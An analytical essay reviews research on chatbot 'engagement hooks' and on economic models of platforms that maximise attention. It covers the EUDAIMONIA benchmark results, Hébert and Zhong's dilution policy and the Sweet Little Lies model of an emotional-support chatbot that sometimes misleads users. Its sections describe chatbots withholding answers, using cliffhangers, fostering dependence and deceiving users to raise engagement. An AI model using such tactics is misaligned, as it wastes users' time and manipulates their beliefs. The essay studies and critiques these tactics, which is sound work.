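Companion apps are an extreme case. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for general-purpose models from real messages people had sent to ChatGPT. They gave 969 opening messages to 26 models, the newest from September 2026, and had Claude Opus 4.6 judge the replies against nine rules. One rule forbids engagement hooks, defined as tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependence beyond what the user asked for.

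The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, found hooks in 49.3% of the replies it checked for them. GPT-5.4 found hooks in 79.3% of the same replies. A comparison with human annotators on twenty replies suggests the lower figure is more accurate. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other about hooks 95% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 82.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 57.5%.

Even the lower figure doesn't mean that half of everyday replies contain a hook. Huang and colleagues checked for hooks only on messages that had already drawn one from ChatGPT or one of three older models. Two thirds of the messages were rewrites meant to make violations of the rules more likely. Their definition of a hook is broad, covering not only cliffhangers and deliberate withholding but also "I'm always here for you" and an affectionate sign-off after the answer to a factual question. The verdicts on hooks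 were unstable, changing in 14 of 36 comparisons when the researchers reworded a few messages without changing the meaning.

Comparisons between models are more reliable, because judges from three companies ranked the models in nearly the same order. Across all nine rules, xAI's Grok 3 failed the most checks (67.3%), and Grok 4.7, released nineteen months later, failed the fewest (13.8%). Grok 4.7 also had the lowest rate of hooks. GPT-6 Astra (19.2%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (28.6%) are more capable than Grok 4.7 but failed more checks. Letting Claude Opus 4.6 reason at length before replying hardly changed its rate of hooks, which was 36.3% without reasoning and 34.1% with the largest allowance. So a company can reduce hooks quickly, and they are not an unavoidable side effect of ability.

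Hooks also appear later in conversations. Huang and colleagues found 229 real conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply broke none of their rules but a later one did. These conversations contained 273 violations, counting each rule once per conversation, and 126 were engagement hooks. In a separate test, they had a language model play the user and continue conversations for three more exchanges. When the first reply had broken a rule, the chatbot broke the same rule again in 82% of cases. When the first reply had not broken the rule, a later reply did in 46% of cases.

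### Telling help from prolongation

Follow-up questions are often the right response. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child, the chatbot needs to ask for the child's age and weight. Short answers with an offer of detail suit people in a hurry. A maths tutor who gives a hint instead of the answer does so because the student learns more by finding it.

To tell whether a chatbot is withholding content to prolong a conversation, one can check whether it could have given that content at once. A chatbot that asks for a child's weight before giving a dose could not have, because the safe dose depends on the weight. A chatbot that mentions a warning sign most gardeners miss, without naming it, could have named it just as quickly. One that hints at something more when the user says goodbye could also have simply said it. Huang and colleagues use a similar criterion for cliffhangers.

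The test is too strict for the watering schedule, which the chatbot could have included but many gardeners would not want. A better standard is what the user would choose if they knew what was on offer. When the chatbot writes "I can write you a watering schedule", the man knows what he would get and can decide whether he wants it, whereas "there's a watering trick that few people know" makes him continue the conversation to find out. By the same standard, the tutor's hint is fine if the student came to learn and irritating if she only wanted to check her result.

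An auditor can check whether a chatbot's request for context affects its advice by answering the question in several ways and comparing the replies. If the man gets the same three causes whether he says his plants are in pots or in the ground, the question only added a turn to the conversation.

These checks apply to the reply and don't show why the chatbot produced it. They are also based on the assumption that the chatbot has content to withhold, which may be wrong for a language model. A language model generates text a few letters or a word at a time, so when it offers to reveal a surprising mistake, it may not yet have selected one. If the user accepts, the model has to generate something that fits the offer, whether or not a surprising mistake exists.

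### From time to belief

None of this research measured whether prolonging a conversation changed what people believed. De Freitas and colleagues recorded time, messages, words, feelings and intentions, while Jarboui and Memari recorded rounds and purchases. Huang and colleagues scored replies that no user had received.

Time spent talking to a chatbot is a poor measure of how much it changes a user's beliefs, and the people it misleads most could be the ones who engage least. A participant may spend 82 more seconds finding out what Jessie wanted to say without changing any opinion. The user who stopped after six alarming flu-shot headlines had a short session but left with a badly distorted belief.

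An experiment could test this directly by giving all participants the same facts about a vaccine, either in one message or in instalments that each end with an offer to say more. Participants could leave at any time, and the researchers would ask all of them, including those who left early, how likely they think the vaccine is to be dangerous.

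## A model of a system that wants the user to stay

In *Engagement Maximization* (March 2026 version, forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*), the economists Hébert and Zhong model a platform that cares only about holding a user's attention and a user who understands exactly how it does so. In their model, the platform does best by sending her nothing useful most of the time, with a small chance at every moment of sending a message that settles her question. She leaves more certain than she would have chosen to be, and on balance she gains nothing from the visit.

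### What each side wants

Suppose a woman is choosing between two phone contracts and starts out giving each a 50% chance of being the one that suits her better. The right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1. If she stops reading when she is 80% sure, she picks the likelier contract and can expect 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Hébert and Zhong write û(q) for the expected payoff from her best choice when her belief is q. Here û(q) = 2p − 1, where p is the probability she gives to the likelier contract.

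Time costs her κ per unit until she decides. She chooses when to stop, and tries to make this as large as possible:

E[û(q_τ) − κτ]

τ is the moment she stops, q_τ is what she believes at that moment, and E is the average over everything that might happen. In Hébert and Zhong's numerical example κ is 2. If the unit of time is an hour, an hour costs her as much as the difference between choosing right and choosing wrong, so this is a small decision.

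She can also take in only so much at once. The model measures her certainty with a function H, which is low when she is unsure and rises as she gets surer, and H can rise by no more than χ per unit of time on average. In the example χ is 1 and H is the negative of Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory:

H(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

H is −0.693 at 50% and 0 at certainty, so going from undecided to certain takes her at least 0.693 hours (42 minutes) on average. Because the limit applies to the average, a minute of steady progress can use the same capacity as a minute with a small chance of a complete answer and otherwise nothing.

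The platform chooses what signals to send the user and when. It earns the average rise in another function, G, between her arrival and her departure. When G equals H, which Hébert and Zhong describe as the case where all engagement is profitable, the platform gains equally from anything she learns. Maximising its earnings then amounts to maximising the time she spends learning, as long as it keeps her working at full capacity. The platform knows her preferences perfectly and doesn't care which contract she picks.

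In the model, the user knows how the platform chooses its signals, updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule, and can leave whenever she likes. The platform can keep her only by making staying worthwhile for her.

### Reducing a conversation to a single choice

There are endless ways to spread information over an hour, and the platform has to pick the best of them. Hébert and Zhong simplify the problem with two inequalities. Since she could have left at the start with û(q₀), where q₀ is her prior, what she learns must on average be worth her time:

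E[û(q_τ) − û(q₀)] ≥ κ E[τ]

And since she can't learn faster than her capacity allows:

E[H(q_τ) − H(q₀)] ≤ χ E[τ]

Both contain the average time she spends, so they can be joined:

E[û(q_τ) − û(q₀)] ≥ κ E[τ] ≥ (κ/χ) E[H(q_τ) − H(q₀)]

The left side is the value of what she learns, and the right side is the value to her of the shortest time in which she could learn it. Neither side depends on the order or timing of the messages, so the platform only has to choose the distribution of beliefs she might hold when she leaves. The average of those beliefs must equal her prior, as in Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, and what she learns must be worth at least as much to her as that time. Among the distributions that meet both conditions, the platform chooses the one with the largest average rise in G.

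This static problem omits the risk that the user leaves partway through, so its solution is an upper limit on what the platform could achieve with any sequence of messages.

Hébert and Zhong show that the best spread maximises

E[û(q) − (κ/χ)H(q) + λG(q)]

where λ converts engagement into the user's units of payoff and takes whatever value makes the constraint hold exactly. If G equals H, the last two terms combine into −(κ/χ − λ)H(q). The problem she would solve for herself is the same except that it has κ/χ there, without the λ. So the platform gives her the information that somebody whose time was cheaper would have chosen. In the phone example λ is about 1.2, which means that the platform acts as if an hour of her time cost 0.8 instead of 2.

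### Dilution

The platform still has to keep her from leaving before it has delivered all this information. If it made her steadily more certain, she would leave once a little more certainty was no longer worth the wait, which is earlier than the platform wants.

Hébert and Zhong's solution is dilution, a policy of sending rare but highly informative signals with nothing informative in between. At every moment there is the same small chance that a decisive signal arrives. If it does, her belief jumps to one of the final beliefs in the chosen spread, and she stops. The signal is equally likely to arrive whichever contract is better, so its absence tells her nothing, and until it comes she believes exactly what she believed at the start. It arrives at the rate

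α = χ / E[H(q_τ) − H(q₀)]

This rate uses her whole capacity. The more informative the signal is, the rarer it has to be.

The user keeps waiting because her position stays the same until a signal arrives. After twenty minutes without one, she is as undecided as when she arrived, and her expected remaining wait is just as long. She can't get those twenty minutes back, so if starting was worthwhile, continuing is too. Dilution therefore reaches the upper limit from the static problem, so no other sequence of messages could hold more of her attention.

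In a chatbot, dilution would be a series of replies, each with the same small chance of containing the fact that decides which contract the woman chooses. Replies without that fact would leave her no closer to choosing.

### The example in numbers

If she stops at certainty p, she can expect a payoff of 2p − 1. Getting there takes ln 2 + H(p) hours on average, since χ is 1 and H starts at −ln 2, and each hour costs 2. Her net gain is

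(2p − 1) − 2[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

If she could choose the information herself, she would maximise her net gain. Its slope is 2 − 2 ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when the odds p/(1 − p) equal e, or about 2.72 to 1. That gives p = e/(1 + e), or 73.1%. The payoff there is 0.462. Subtracting 0.222 for the average time of 0.111 hours leaves a net gain of 0.240.

The platform wants p to be as high as she will tolerate, which is the point where her net gain falls to zero:

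2p − 1 = 2[ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]

This equation has a trivial solution at p = 50% and another at about 92.4%, which can be found by trial and error. At the second solution, the payoff is 0.848 and the average time is 0.424 hours, which subtracts 0.848.

| Certainty when she stops | Expected payoff | Average time | Cost of that time | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 1 minute | 0.04 | 0.16 |
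| 73.1% (her choice) | 0.46 | 7 minutes | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 12 minutes | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 22 minutes | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| 92.4% (the platform's choice) | 0.85 | 25 minutes | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 30 minutes | 0.99 | −0.09 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 42 minutes | 1.39 | −0.39 |

Under dilution, the platform's signal arrives at a rate of 1/0.424, or 2.36 per hour, which is about a 4% chance each minute. The signal is worth 0.848 to the user, so her expected gain from an hour of waiting is 2.36 × 0.848 = 2, exactly what she loses by waiting. She is therefore indifferent between staying and leaving at every moment, and the model assumes that she stays when indifferent.

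The platform cannot keep a user as long if she arrives with a view. If she leans 60 to 40 towards one contract, the same calculation gives a final certainty of 85% and an average visit of 15 minutes. If she arrives more than 73.1% sure, she leaves at once, because no information the platform could send would be worth the time it takes to absorb.

### Why she gains nothing

In a result Hébert and Zhong call striking, the user is no better off than if she could receive no information at all. If she had anything to gain from the visit, the platform could keep making the signal a little more decisive and rarer until the gain was gone. Her freedom to leave protects her from an expected loss but doesn't give her any of the benefit.

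The user breaks even only on average. The wait is random, and about 37% of users wait longer than the average of 25 minutes, so they spend more time than the answer is worth. About 9% are still waiting after an hour. These users will regret the visit, even though staying was a reasonable choice at every moment.

Other models of a sender who wants something from the receiver have the same feature. The judge in the prosecutor example is right about 70% of defendants whether she acquits everyone or follows the investigation. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an emotional-support chatbot that profits when a user engages and can send signals about her emotional state. If the user has the same starting probability and threshold as the judge, the chatbot can raise her rate of engagement from zero to 60% by occasionally misleading her, without changing her expected payoff.

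The result also holds when she can learn the whole answer instantly. In *Attention Capture*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2022) show that a designer who wants to hold her attention can keep her waiting, then reveal the whole truth when she stops. They compare this to a platform that shows an unskippable advert, then either gives her the full answer or shows her another advert. With the phone contracts, a platform maximising her time would reveal the right one after half an hour on average. The answer is worth 1 to her and half an hour of her time is also worth 1, so again she gains nothing. This version may be closer to many chatbot conversations, since a chatbot can often state the deciding fact in one sentence.

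Hébert and Zhong's result requires the decision to have fairly low stakes. They assume that learning everything the platform would like to teach the user would take time worth more to her than the knowledge. In the example, the time needed to reach certainty is worth 1.39 to her and certainty is worth 1. If the stakes were ten times higher relative to her time, so that κ was 0.2, that time would be worth only 0.14. On her own, she would read until she was 99.995% sure. A platform that profits from what she learns could barely push her further, and she would keep most of the benefit. But a platform that profits from time alone could delay the answer. Since an hour would be worth 0.2 to her and the answer is worth 1, it could hold her for five hours on average.

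### Why her beliefs become more extreme

The woman would choose to stop at either 27% or 73% for a given contract, but the platform keeps her until she reaches about 8% or 92%, outside that range. Hébert and Zhong's Proposition 3 generalises this to any number of possibilities, showing that the platform never lets her go at a belief where she would have chosen to stop, or at any average of those beliefs.

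At 73%, the benefit to her of a little more certainty almost exactly offsets the drawback of a longer visit, so going slightly further does her hardly any harm. The platform, however, gains as much from each extra minute as from any earlier one. Going from 73% to 80% reduces her net gain by less than 0.03 but lengthens her visit by 74%. Even a company that cared mostly about its users and only slightly about engagement would therefore have an incentive to keep her somewhat past 73%.

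The proposition has three exceptions. The platform can't draw the user towards more extreme beliefs if no information is worth her time, or if she would have reached certainty on her own, since no belief is more extreme than that. The third is a technical case in which the platform's gain from further learning drops abruptly at exactly the beliefs where she would have stopped. Hébert and Zhong rule it out by assuming that G is smooth.

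### Extreme beliefs that are usually right

In this model, users who end up with more extreme beliefs are justified in their extra certainty. Those who leave 92.4% sure are right 92.4% of the time. Out of a thousand women, about 269 would pick the wrong contract if they chose their own information, compared with about 76 if the platform chose it.

The system harms the women by taking up their time. Each spends about 19 minutes more than she would have chosen to, or 313 hours in total. The extra time leads to 193 better choices, but a better choice and an hour are each worth 2 in the model, so the women lose more than they gain.

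The platform leaves some people confident and wrong. Of the thousand women, 76 are 92.4% sure that the worse contract is the better one, but none of those who chose their own information would be more than 73.1% sure of either contract. Interviews with people who left a platform convinced of something false therefore can't refute the model. Refuting it would take evidence that users who are 92% sure are right less than 92% of the time.

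Hébert and Zhong connect their result to the "rabbit holes" that critics of recommendation algorithms describe, though they call this a loose interpretation. The comparison fits how deep users go, but it doesn't explain why someone would end up with a false belief, such as that the Earth is flat.

### A jump instead of a drift

In the model, the user's belief also changes all at once, rather than growing a little stronger with every exchange as in the usual account of how engagement changes minds. If a researcher asked the woman for her probability every five minutes, she would answer 50% each time until the signal came, then 92% or 8%. Hébert and Zhong interpret this as a reason for a platform to favour sensational claims, which change a reader's mind a lot or not at all, over qualified ones.

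A study that reported only averages could miss these jumps in belief. Suppose the researcher tracked a thousand such women, including those who had left, and averaged how sure each was of her preferred contract. The average would rise smoothly from 50% to 64% after ten minutes and 73% after twenty, although no individual's belief had risen smoothly.

With an even prior, dilution is the only optimal policy in this example. If she starts at 40%, other policies are also optimal, and under some of them her belief moves back and forth between 40% and 60% before the final jump. But it can't rise gradually past 60% towards certainty, because she would then be too sure for the rest of the wait to be worthwhile. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's construction, a person who is still waiting becomes less certain over time. Neither model produces a slowly growing conviction, so something else must explain it when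 it occurs.

### Why it covers few topics in depth

Suppose the platform could also tell the woman about celebrity divorces, which don't interest her. If all engagement earns money, the platform earns as much from a minute she spends on divorces as from a minute she spends on phone contracts. Under Hébert and Zhong's Proposition 4, it should still stick to phone contracts.

This is because she stays only for what is useful to her. Each hour lowers her payoff by 2, so she will stay for at most half an hour per unit of payoff she gains from the visit. If the platform makes her 73% sure about the contract, which is worth 0.46, she will stay for 14 minutes. The contract takes up about seven of those minutes, so the platform can fill the other seven with divorces. If it uses the whole visit to make her 92% sure, she will stay for 25 minutes. Divorces take up her time without giving her a reason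 to stay longer. A platform that earned money only from her attention to the divorces would still prefer the 14-minute mixture.

The proof assumes that the topics are unrelated, so learning about one gives the user no information about the other, and that entropy is the right measure of how hard things are to learn. Hébert and Zhong conclude that a platform should cover fewer topics in more depth than its user would like, but their proposition supports only the part about depth. The user would have skipped the divorces too, so the platform covers the topic she wants and departs from her preferences only in how long it spends on phone contracts.

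The same mathematics also applies to a classroom, where most people would welcome the result. The teacher values all learning, but the students care only about passing a test. The best way to engage them is to teach only what is on the test, but more thoroughly than they would have chosen. The students get no benefit by their own reckoning, because the model includes only their test score and the time they give up. They still gain if the extra knowledge is useful later.

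### How well a chatbot fits

The paper is about feeds and teachers, but some of its assumptions fit chatbots better. The strongest is that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly. In its August 2026 post about advertising, OpenAI writes that people tell ChatGPT what they want to accomplish, what matters to them and what constraints they face. Its examples, such as choosing software for a business or planning a renovation, are questions that end in a decision, as in the model. Another assumption is that the platform can send any signal it likes, which fits a chatbot because it writes each message for the user it is talking to.

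Users do seem to be put off by waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government site where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots. Busy servers delayed some answers, whatever the question. When an answer took twice as long as usual, the chance that the visitor asked a second question fell by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. People apparently tolerate an ordinary wait but lose patience with a long one, whereas κ is the same for every minute. The study also concerns waiting for text to appear, which is different from reading text that doesn't help.

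Chen and colleagues also looked at WildChat, a large collection of real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. Users wrote again after 17.6% of first replies and 73.5% of later ones. If ChatGPT had been diluting its answers and users were all alike, they would have been equally likely to leave after every reply. The obvious explanation is that most people got what they came for in the first reply, which a chatbot built to keep them talking would have withheld. But the figures can't rule out dilution in the longer conversations, because people with quick questions leave early and those who remain probably have longer tasks.

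Other assumptions fit chatbots less well. In the model, the user's attention is pure profit, but a chatbot company pays for the computing behind every reply, even the useless ones. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) includes this cost in a model of whether an AI answer service should put adverts in its replies. Users in this model can also subscribe or switch to a rival. The service should show an advert only when the immediate revenue is worth more than the user's future custom, and competition makes adverts even less attractive. In simulations, heavy advertising raised revenue at first but drove users away, and removing the adverts later didn't make up for the loss. These results don't directly cover withheld information, but a user who gets tired of waiting can switch for the same reasons.

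A rival would change the result in the phone example. When the woman leaves Hébert and Zhong's platform, she has to decide with what she already knows. Suppose instead that another chatbot would give her exactly the information she would choose for herself, and switching takes three minutes. Leaving is now worth 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14 to her, and the platform has to offer at least that much. It can keep her only until she is 86% sure, which takes 17.5 minutes on average instead of 25. If switching took no time, she would get exactly the information she would choose. How far a company can prolong conversations therefore depends partly on how easily its users can switch, which is harder when its chatbot remembers two years of their lives.

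The model also ends when she decides, so it leaves out return visits, which chatbot companies watch closely. In practice, some kinds of engagement also earn more than others. OpenAI reports that most advertising campaigns on ChatGPT now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so a long conversation without a click may earn very little.

The platform in the model can also make its signal as accurate as it wants. A chatbot may well be able to work out which phone contract is cheaper, but there may be no message that would justify 92% certainty about whether a new drug will help a particular patient. A chatbot could still write a message that seemed to justify it, and a user who believed that message would be overconfident in a way that the model rules out.

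In Hébert and Zhong's model, the user can at each moment only keep reading or leave. A chatbot user, unlike someone reading a feed, can also ask for the answer directly, for example by typing "just tell me which one is cheaper". If the chatbot complies, she gets close to the user-optimal benchmark without leaving. But this only helps users who notice that they are waiting for an answer, and a run of fluent, friendly replies about data allowances may not feel like waiting.

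## Which assumptions the prediction depends on

Hébert and Zhong's baseline model predicts that the undecided phone buyer leaves 92% sure of her choice, when she would have stopped at 73%, and that the visit is worth nothing to her on balance. Under most changes to the model's assumptions, the visit is still worth nothing to the user. But in most variants she ends up no surer of her decision than she would have chosen to be, and the platform harms her by wasting her time. In the phone examples below, the right contract is still worth 1 to the buyer and the wrong one −1, and each hour she spends subtracts 2.

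### What the platform earns money from

In the baseline, the platform earns from anything the user learns. Suppose instead that it earns only from her attention to material irrelevant to her choice, such as sponsored stories about a celebrity couple. Under Hébert and Zhong's Proposition 5, she then gets exactly the useful information she would have chosen, mixed with material she would have skipped.

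In the phone example, this is the earlier 14-minute visit. She spends about seven minutes on the contract, which makes her 73% sure about it, and seven on the couple. If she starts out undecided about whether they will divorce, she leaves about 74% sure of the answer. The platform could not get her to spend more time on gossip by making her surer about the contract, because beyond 73% the extra information is worth less to her than the minutes it takes.

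This result holds only if the user can't skip the gossip. Hébert and Zhong have in mind clickbait and "stealth marketing", which look like useful content. She can ignore a labelled advert below a chatbot's answer, but a sponsor's product worked into the explanation is harder to avoid.

Hébert and Zhong link the baseline to adverts that appear in proportion to how much the user reads, and Proposition 5 to adverts that earn money only when the user clicks. A company could therefore change what its users learn by changing how it bills advertisers, though the users would gain nothing under either arrangement.

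The user may also pay for the conversation herself. Zhai's *The Optimal Level of Consultation* (2025) models a seller of information whose customer pays to learn before taking an irreversible action. The seller gives the least informative signals to customers who are close to indifferent, since they have the most reason to keep paying. In Hébert and Zhong's example, by contrast, an undecided user receives the most decisive signal. Zhai's seller sets how precise the information is, while Hébert and Zhong's platform can send any signal, including a rare but decisive one.

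### Beliefs that move in small steps

The platform can hold the phone buyer past 73% only if her belief jumps. If her belief can only rise gradually, she leaves when it reaches 73%. Hébert and Zhong's Proposition 7 shows that if beliefs must move continuously and there are only two possibilities, the platform can do no better than give her the information she would have chosen. The platform's motive hasn't changed, but she now keeps the whole gain of 0.24.

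The same reasoning applies to larger steps. If no single reply could move her belief by more than five percentage points, she would end up at most about 78% sure, because she must have been below 73% before the last reply.

The size of the steps probably depends on the subject. A user choosing between phone contracts can decide as soon as she learns that one network has no signal at her address, but a single fact is unlikely to settle whether she should change careers. It should therefore be harder to keep a rational user too long on questions where the evidence comes in small pieces.

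With more than two possibilities, the platform regains some influence over the user's beliefs. It still can't move them further in the direction she would have chosen, but it can move them in other directions. For example, it can teach her more about why one contract is better when she only needs to know which one is.

### A user who can take in everything at once

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model assumes no limit on how fast the phone buyer can learn. Under that assumption, she would choose to find out immediately which contract is right, but the platform makes her wait half an hour on average. She still ends up with exactly the belief she wanted, so the platform distorts only the timing.

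But the user loses more than in the baseline, because her best possible net gain is 1 instead of 0.24 and the platform leaves her with nothing in both cases. Hébert and Zhong cite four papers with no limit on learning in which decisive signals are also rare and the user also benefits minimally. They take this as a sign that these features are robust.

### A user who misjudges her time

The phone buyer's freedom to leave protects her from an expected loss only if she values her time correctly. Suppose she values an hour at 1.5 when it is really worth 2 to her. By the baseline calculation, the platform can keep her until she is 99.5% sure, which takes 40 minutes on average. She believes she is breaking even, but her true payoff is 0.99 − 1.32 = −0.33, so she would have been better off choosing at random.

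Hébert and Zhong contrast their explanation of heavy use with that of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), who emphasise users whose preferences are inconsistent over time. People who say they spend hours on a platform and get little from it could be rational users who are no better or worse off for using it, or users with inconsistent preferences who are worse off.

### When the user and the platform disagree at the start

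In the baseline, the platform and the user start with the same probabilities. For cases where these differ, Hébert and Zhong cite *Getting the Agent to Wait*, by Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh (2024), who find that the platform often caters to the user's bias by starting with signals that agree with what she already thinks.

The phone example shows why. Suppose the user thinks there is a 70% chance that contract A is right, while the platform thinks the chance is 50%. She can absorb any message at once, and the platform wants as much of her time as possible. Choosing A immediately would give her an expected payoff of 0.4, and certainty would give her 1, so she will wait up to 18 minutes on average for the full answer. She calculates that average with her own probabilities, so a long wait if B is right adds little to it. The platform thinks B is more likely than she does, so it gains by making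 her wait longer when B is right.

The platform can do so by only ever confirming A. If A is right, the platform confirms it immediately in four cases out of seven and at a random later time in the other three. If B is right, it never sends a decisive message, and after 42 minutes without a confirmation she can be sure of B. The timing can keep her just willing to wait throughout.

| | If A is right | If B is right | Average by her odds | Average by the platform's odds |
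|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same delay for both answers | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Confirmations of A only | 8 minutes | 42 minutes | 18 minutes | 25 minutes |

The second policy looks like flattery to an observer because every decisive message agrees with the user. But she ends up certain and correct because she understands that silence is evidence against A. A user who didn't notice this could leave after half an hour still favouring A.

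Whether she benefits depends on whose odds were right. By her own odds, she breaks even. If the platform's odds were right, choosing A at once would have gained her nothing, and the visit is worth about 0.18 to her because it corrects her overconfidence. But the same answer would have been worth 0.4 if the delay had been equal for both contracts.

Saeedi, Shen and Shourideh find that when a platform doesn't know which way a user leans, it first engages users of both leanings and then caters to one. They also find that personalised strategies reveal information more slowly than a single strategy for everyone, but that the information is of higher quality.

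### When the sender also wants a particular choice

A platform that earns a commission on contract B has a stake in what the user chooses as well as how long she stays. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2021) study such a sender in *Keeping the Listener Engaged*. Providing information takes time and effort for the sender, as listening does for the receiver, who can stop at any moment. The sender can't promise what it will reveal later.

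Persuasion can fail completely. If the user expects the sender to offer only enough evidence to tip her towards B, listening isn't worth the effort, and she decides at once. The sender then has only an instant to persuade her and does best by offering exactly that minimal evidence, as she expected.

An optimistic user can also be right. Suppose she expects the sender to continue until she is 75% sure of B. If it stops when she is 50% sure, to get her to buy, she waits for it to resume. The sender gains nothing by stopping early, so it continues, as she expected.

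Che and colleagues prove that as the costs of talking and listening approach zero, almost any outcome between the sender's ideal and full disclosure can be an equilibrium. The following figures come from their formulas, assuming negligible costs and a user who starts out 30% sure that B is right.

| How sure of B she is when she buys it | Chance that she buys B | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
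| 50% | 60% | 0.40 |
| 75% | 40% | 0.80 |
| 100% | 30% | 1.00 |

Without any information she would choose A and expect 0.40, so her gain can range from nothing to the full value of the answer. In all three rows, she is certain that A is right whenever she chooses it, but she may be only barely persuaded when she buys B. The commission therefore makes her beliefs lopsided instead of extreme in both directions.

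The sender can try to persuade the receiver of B in three ways. In what Che and colleagues call confidence building, the sender looks for conclusive evidence against B and usually finds none. For example, a salesperson might check whether a rare drawback applies to a customer. Each drawback ruled out makes the customer a little surer of B, while finding one convinces her that B is false. In confidence spending, the sender looks for rare, conclusive evidence for B, and each failure to find it makes the receiver more doubtful. Confidence preserving mixes the two searches so that her belief doesn't change until the sender finds evidence for or against B.

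If the sender has more to gain from a sale than the user has from choosing well, and the target is below about 94% certainty, confidence building is the sender's best method for as long as the user listens. A rational user's belief in B then rises gradually with each reply unless bad news arrives, whereas in the baseline model she becomes convinced in a jump. Her conviction is also justified, in that users who reach 75% certainty are right 75% of the time.

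### Promises and rivals

Hébert and Zhong first assume that the platform can commit to a plan. This assumption could fail in practice, because companies retrain their systems on new data, which could lead a system to abandon its original plan for short-term gains. But their Theorem 2 shows that, in this model, the platform does just as well without commitment. Under dilution, the user never has anything to gain from the rest of the visit, so the platform has nothing to take from the user by changing course.

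Losing commitment does rule out some of the other optimal plans. For example, if the user's belief starts at 40%, the platform can no longer let it move gradually between 40% and 60%. Near 50%, she would expect to gain from the information still to come, and the platform would be tempted to make her wait longer for it. Her belief can still jump directly between 40% and 60%, since she is equally uncertain at both.

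Commitment matters more when the sender cares about the timing of a decision. In *Persuading the Principal to Wait*, Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov (2020) find that the best way to make someone postpone a decision is to promise full disclosure later. Without commitment, that promise is credible only if the sender's bias is small, and a sender with a larger bias releases information gradually instead.

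Competition between chatbots can help the user, because she can switch when one of them withholds something. In the 2020 version of Knoepfle's *Dynamic Competition for Attention*, senders who compete for a decision maker's attention pass on everything they know in the shortest possible time. The 2024 version gives a condition on the information and the decision under which the senders can pass on everything they know. *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019) reaches a similar result for two senders trying to persuade a receiver for whom attention takes effort. If it takes enough effort, the senders give her as much information as she would have acquired with full access to what both know.

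Competition does not guarantee this. Gentzkow and Kamenica's *Competition in Persuasion* shows that the effect of adding senders is ambiguous in general and depends on which signals each sender can send. In *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026), a sender with a small budget for reports can do best by staying silent, so a second source may add nothing.

### A chatbot that sometimes misleads

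*Sweet Little Lies*, a paper in progress by Pahuja, Guo and Syed, applies Bayesian persuasion to emotional-support chatbots. In this framework, a sender chooses what evidence to produce and a rational receiver knows how the sender chose it, as in the example of the prosecutor and the judge.

Kamenica and Gentzkow solve such problems by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 while the judge's probability of guilt is below 50%, and 1 from there on. A signal splits the judge's prior into several possible posteriors. If there are two, the sender's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line between their points on the graph. The best line for the prosecutor runs from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at a belief of 50%. Its height at the judge's prior of 30% is 0.6, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants.

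The graph also shows why the prosecutor's signal leaves the judge certain of innocence when she acquits and exactly indifferent when she convicts. Leaving her any doubt when she acquits would waste some probability of guilt that could have supported a conviction, and so would making her more than 50% sure of guilt when she convicts.

*Sweet Little Lies* assumes that the user either needs emotional support or is well. Her payoff is 1 − x if she engages with the chatbot when she needs support, x if she stays away when she is well, and 0 otherwise. She therefore engages if she thinks the probability that she needs support is at least x. The chatbot knows her true state and gains whenever she engages.

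With a prior p below x, the chatbot's best strategy is to tell every user who needs support that she does, and to say the same to a fraction of those who are well:

fraction misled = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − x) / x]

If p is 0.3 and x is 0.5, that fraction is 3/7, or 43%. Of a thousand such users, 300 need support. All 300 hear that they need it, and so do 300 of the 700 who are well. Anyone who gets this message is 50% sure that it is true, which is just enough to make her engage.

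| | Users who engage | Users who make the right choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 0 | 700 | 0.35 |
| Truthful chatbot | 300 | 1,000 | 0.50 |
| Misleading chatbot | 600 | 700 | 0.35 |

Pahuja, Guo and Syed conclude that deception can raise engagement without reducing the user's payoff. This is true if the alternative is no chatbot, but a truthful chatbot would give her a payoff of 0.50. They omit this case because they treat a truthful chatbot like one that sends no signals, and say that the user never engages with either. But a user who trusted a truthful chatbot would engage when it told her that she needed support.

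Even the comparison with no chatbot holds only on average. The misleading chatbot helps 300 people who would otherwise have gone without support, but it also draws in 300 who did not need any, and the first group's gains cancel out the second group's losses.

The result also requires the user to know how often the chatbot misleads people. A developer could fix this rate in training, but users can't observe it. If they believed every message, the chatbot could tell all thousand users that they needed support. They would all engage, only 300 would be right to do so, and the average payoff would fall to 0.15.

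### When users know something about themselves

Pahuja, Guo and Syed extend their model to users with some insight into how they are doing. Each user feels either well or unwell, and her feeling is correct with probability α. The chatbot doesn't know how she feels. To persuade even those who feel well, it has to mislead less often, so the fraction misled is multiplied by (1 − α)/α.

The paper's printed engagement rate doesn't follow from this strategy. The chatbot still tells everyone who needs support that she does, and they all engage, so the rate should be

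p + p × [(1 − x) / x] × [(1 − α) / α]

The paper gives (p/x) × (1 − α)/α instead. If p is 0.3, x is 0.5 and feelings are right 80% of the time (α = 0.8), this formula gives 15%, even though all of the 30% who need support engage.

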